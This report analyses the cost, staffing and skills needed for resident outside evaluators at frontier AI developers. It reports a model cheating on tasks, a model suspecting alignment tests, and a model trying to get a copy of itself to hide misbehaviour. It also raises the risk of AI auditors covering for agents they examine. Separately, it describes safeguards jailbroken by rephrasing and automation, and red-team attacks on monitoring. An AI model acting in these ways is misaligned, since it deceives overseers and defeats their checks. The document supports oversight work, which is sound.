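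The rest of the field is also small. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told NPR that it consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. One of the fastest growing is Vals AI, a for-profit company that went from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round. It mainly tests how well models perform industry-specific tasks, so its growth adds little capacity for measuring loss-of-control risk.

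Each US nuclear reactor site has at least two resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's staff proposed 1,245 hours of routine inspection a year for a typical site, which is about two-thirds of one person's 1,800-hour working year. Reactor owners pay for most of the NRC's budget through fees. An AI developer would probably need more inspectors than a reactor site, because its models and software change much faster than a reactor does.

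### What the money pays for

**Evaluators' pay.** In job adverts from March 2026, METR (2026) offered technical staff a base salary of $285,548 to $503,116, and said it might pay exceptional researchers much more. Apollo Research is placing six people at OpenAI for four months, which amounts to two person-years of work. At METR's advertised salaries, that would cost between $0.6 million and $1 million, before benefits and other overheads.

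Short exercises can cost much less. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring, which would cost $16,000 to $29,000 in salary at the advertised rates. In October, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks on a similar exercise at OpenAI.

An evaluator who limits computing to save money may underestimate what a model can do. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test of hacking ability by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which raising the limit on each attempt from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent. Performance was still rising at the higher limit. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, the higher limit would raise the maximum cost of an attempt from $50 to $500.

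Developers often pay for the computing that outside evaluators use. OpenAI will cover Transluce's computing during its six-week pilot, and METR uses free tokens from several companies. But a developer that supplies the tokens can limit how thoroughly an evaluator tests its model.

**Security.** METR (2026) reports that attackers stole a key for using public AI models in March 2026. Attackers later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes that they reached no sensitive information in either case, but it had to investigate both with help from security consultants. It also advertised a salary of up to $428,581 for an engineer with at least eight years' experience to run its cloud systems and help maintain their security. An organisation with fewer than 50 people needs such expertise as much as a large one does. When evaluators work on site, the developer can cover some of the cost.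 OpenAI, for example, will lend Transluce devices and a workspace.

**The developer's own staff.** During METR's eleven-week assessment of Anthropic, two Anthropic researchers worked closely with about two and a half full-time METR staff. If each researcher gave half their time, Anthropic contributed one hour of work for every two and a half of METR's. The roughly 15 interviews took additional staff time.

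### A rough estimate for five developers

The estimate below is for a team that stays at each of five developers all year.

| Yearly cost at one developer | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | 4 people at $285,548, plus 30 per cent for overheads: $1.48 million | 10 people at $503,116, plus 60 per cent for overheads: $8.05 million |
| Computing | 3,000 test runs of 10 million tokens at $5 per million: $0.15 million | 3,000 test runs of 100 million tokens at $10 per million: $3 million |
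| Security | One engineer at $285,548, plus 30 per cent, shared by five teams: $0.07 million | One engineer at $428,581, plus 60 per cent, and $300,000 for rooms and equipment: $0.99 million |
| Developer's staff | 1 person at $500,000: $0.5 million | 5 people at $1 million each: $5 million |
| Total for one developer | $2.2 million | $17 million |
| Total for five developers | $11 million | $85 million |

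The evaluators' and engineers' salaries come from METR's job adverts, and the token limits come from the AI Security Institute's test. The 3,000 runs match the number of planted actions needed to show that a developer's monitoring misses fewer than 1 in 1,000. The other inputs are assumptions: the size of the teams, the overheads, the price of tokens, the cost of rooms and equipment, and the number and pay of the developer's staff. The estimate leaves out the cost of legal advice, inventing new tests, investigations after incidents, and a second evaluator to repeat some of the measurements.

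Team size has a large effect on cost. With the other low-case assumptions unchanged, increasing the team from four to ten people would double the cost at one developer to about $4.4 million. In the high case, AI tools that let five people do the work of ten would save $4 million per developer, although some of that saving would be spent on extra computing.

Excluding the developers' own staff time, the five teams would cost between about $9 million and $60 million a year. METR's new commitments would pay for all five teams for about eight years at the low estimate, or just over one year at the high estimate, if METR spent the money on nothing else. Koivula and Tlaie's proposed fund, with $10 million to $50 million from each company, could cover even the high estimate if most companies gave more than the minimum. Anthropic alone expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity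 over five years, an average of $200 million a year. That is nearly 12 times the high estimate for one developer, so a lack of money is unlikely to prevent a large developer from having a resident team.

Finding the people may be harder. The five teams would need 20 to 50 evaluators, and METR's entire full-time staff is fewer than 50 people.

### The skills that testing demands

Before running a test, a good evaluator has to know what the result is supposed to show. In its May 2026 advice, OpenAI distinguishes between testing whether a model can do something, testing whether its safeguards withstand an attack, and comparing it with other models. To test dangerous abilities, the evaluator has to be able to build the strongest set-up a capable user would reasonably use.

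The AI Security Institute's test of GPT-5.5's safeguards shows how much skill such testing can take. Its experts took the harmful cyber requests OpenAI had provided and found a way of phrasing them that got every one past the safeguards. They then used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to build software that applied the method automatically over long conversations. A less skilled team might have tried a few hundred simple requests and concluded that the safeguards were strong.

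Evaluators also need to know when a low success rate still matters. If a model's attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, then

expected cost per success = cost per attempt / success rate.

A model that completes a harmful task in only 2 per cent of attempts can still be dangerous. If each attempt costs $50, an attacker can expect to pay $2,500 per success, which many criminals can afford. This assumes that failed attempts do not alert anyone.

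People have to review what the model did as well as its score. METR's automatic scoring of GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model, gave a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that the model had cheated in some of its apparent successes, and after METR adjusted for this, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

Apollo Research found a different problem when it told GPT-5.5 that high scores might lead to restrictions on the model. The model still answered correctly, which suggests that it was not underperforming on purpose. But in 52 per cent of samples, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none when the threat was absent. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have been more reassured than the evidence justified.

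The advice also covers more ordinary faults in tasks, such as a wrong answer key, a missing file or a solution that appeared in the model's training data. Avoiding these faults takes people who can write new tasks and check that each one is solvable and fairly scored.

When outsiders test its models' abilities, OpenAI asks them to run at least a baseline with Codex. This is sensible because many users work with Codex, but OpenAI also benefits when the standard set-up is one in which its models perform well. The advice explicitly leaves open how outsiders should measure a model's tendency to misbehave. It therefore helps more with measuring task length than the rate of unauthorised actions, where there is less experience to draw on.

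### Competing with the developers' salaries

METR says its pay is competitive with technology jobs in the San Francisco Bay Area "excluding equity". Shares in a fast-growing AI company can be worth far more than a salary, and a non-profit has none to offer. It can instead offer work that people consider important, the freedom to publish, and some practical advantages. For example, METR's non-profit status often allows it to sponsor foreign staff for US work visas without entering the annual lottery.

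Careful hiring also takes time. METR says it typically gives applicants interviews, one to three work tests and, ideally, a trial of one to four weeks. New employees then have to learn to handle secrets and work with an AI company's systems. The teams in the high case would be hard to assemble within a year, even if donors paid for them immediately.

A large developer can also buy a whole evaluator, as OpenAI reportedly considered doing with Goodfire. This would remove the evaluator from the pool of potential outside measurers, although its staff could still do useful safety work for the developer.

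### Evaluators who used to work for developers

Some of the people best qualified to inspect AI companies learned their skills by working at them. Beth Barnes spent three years at OpenAI before leaving in 2022 to found what became METR. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that Miles Brundage, who leads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, previously led policy research at OpenAI. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy on the safety of complex systems and has worked in nuclear safety, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers.

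Such experience is useful because a former employee knows where a company keeps its records, which shortcuts engineers take under pressure, and which questions are likely to get an evasive answer. But that person may have friends at the company, own its shares or accept its assumptions too easily. One who left on bad terms could be biased against it. Barnes told TIME that she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees and thought she could argue for safety more effectively from outside. Her criticism doesn't make her judgement wrong, but readers should know when someone has a strong view for or against the company being measured.

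Evaluators' ties to AI companies go beyond former jobs. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with AI company employees. It now has a conflict-of-interest policy that weighs the skills a project needs against potential bias. Excluding everyone with a connection would leave very few qualified people, so disclosure and limits on who assesses which company are more realistic.

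An evaluator's hope of working for a developer may be harder to manage than a past job there, because nobody has to disclose it. An evaluator who wants to join a developer in two years has a reason not to embarrass it now. The protocols for OpenAI's November programme include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". If the evaluator's organisation had to pay for a one-year waiting period, that would add a third to the salary cost of someone who had worked there for three years. If the wait were unpaid, fewer people would want the job.

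OpenAI may also screen Transluce's staff for conflicts of interest before they start work. This makes sense for detecting ties to a competitor, but a developer has less reason to object to an evaluator who is too friendly to it. The evaluator or a neutral body should check for that kind of conflict.

### How much of the work AI could do

AI tools could ease the shortage of experts, and evaluators already automate much of the routine work. METR's evaluation platform, Hawk, runs tests on a large scale in the cloud, and at least one government unit also uses it. It is less clear how far AI can replace people in reading logs and judging what happened.

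Suppose an evaluator has 100,000 records of AI agents' working sessions and can read 200 a day. Reading them all would take 500 working days. If an AI system picked out the 1,000 most suspicious sessions, the evaluator could finish in 20 days, spending five on those sessions and 15 on 3,000 drawn at random from the remaining 99,000. If the random sample contained no harmful session, the evaluator could say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 100 of the 99,000 were harmful.

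This would be a large saving, but people would still have to check a random sample of the sessions the AI did not flag. Otherwise, the evaluator would not know how many harmful sessions the AI had missed.

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied heavily on AI agents during their six days at OpenAI. They acknowledged that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", Mother Jones reports. That was in August 2026, and the gap in judgement may narrow because AI systems are improving quickly.

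Making AI auditors more capable would not make them independent. The best system for the job may come from the company under assessment, and may even be the model under investigation. Such a model could share the blind spots of the agents it examines, and might also deliberately protect them. GPT-5.6 Sol has tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour, and in October METR warned that AI systems could cover up their actions. METR argued that companies should protect the software that records agents' actions as carefully as their most important security systems. An AI auditor with permission to edit or summarise those records would need similar protection.

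Evaluators could use a competitor's model, but they would have to send one company's secrets to another. An openly available model running on a secure computer avoids this problem and does not depend on the developer's permission. But it may be less capable than the agents whose work it has to analyze.

Evaluators can test whichever model they choose by planting harmful sessions in the logs. If they plant 50 and the AI auditor finds 40, its estimated catch rate is 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 66 to 90 per cent. The estimate is reliable only if the planted sessions resemble real ones, because an AI auditor that recognises them as a test could flag every one and still fail to report real misbehaviour.

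For now, AI is most useful for running tests and narrowing down what people have to read. People should still choose the random sample, read the serious cases in full, and decide what the evidence means.

### Would measurement take experts away from safety research?

People who can test frontier models could also work on making them safer. Critics of heavy spending on evaluation argue that skilled researchers, and people able to found and run organisations, would do more good elsewhere. The objection has some force for non-researchers too. In the first half of 2026, METR hired an experienced chief operating officer and someone who had founded a non-profit, both of whom might otherwise have helped build a different kind of safety organisation.

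However, many of the jobs do not require a specialist in AI safety. METR said in its March adverts that it was mainly hiring people to run and improve its evaluations, which depends more on software engineering and project management than on research science. For the cloud engineer's job, METR lists familiarity with AI safety only as a "nice to have", so it could hire an engineer from an ordinary software company without taking anyone away from safety research.

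Measurement can also contribute directly to safety. The three-week exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI exposed weaknesses in the systems meant to catch misbehaving agents. The companies could then fix those weaknesses, which an internal safety researcher might have spent the same three weeks trying to find. This argument is weaker for a measurement that repeats what a developer already knows and doesn't change how anyone builds or uses a model.

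Outside measurement may slow safety research most inside the developers, because the employees who can best explain a monitoring system or an incident are often the people responsible for improving it. In the high case, five developers would together give up the time of 25 employees. They could reduce this burden by keeping clear records and assigning each team a support engineer to handle routine requests, such as finding files, that would otherwise go to senior safety researchers.
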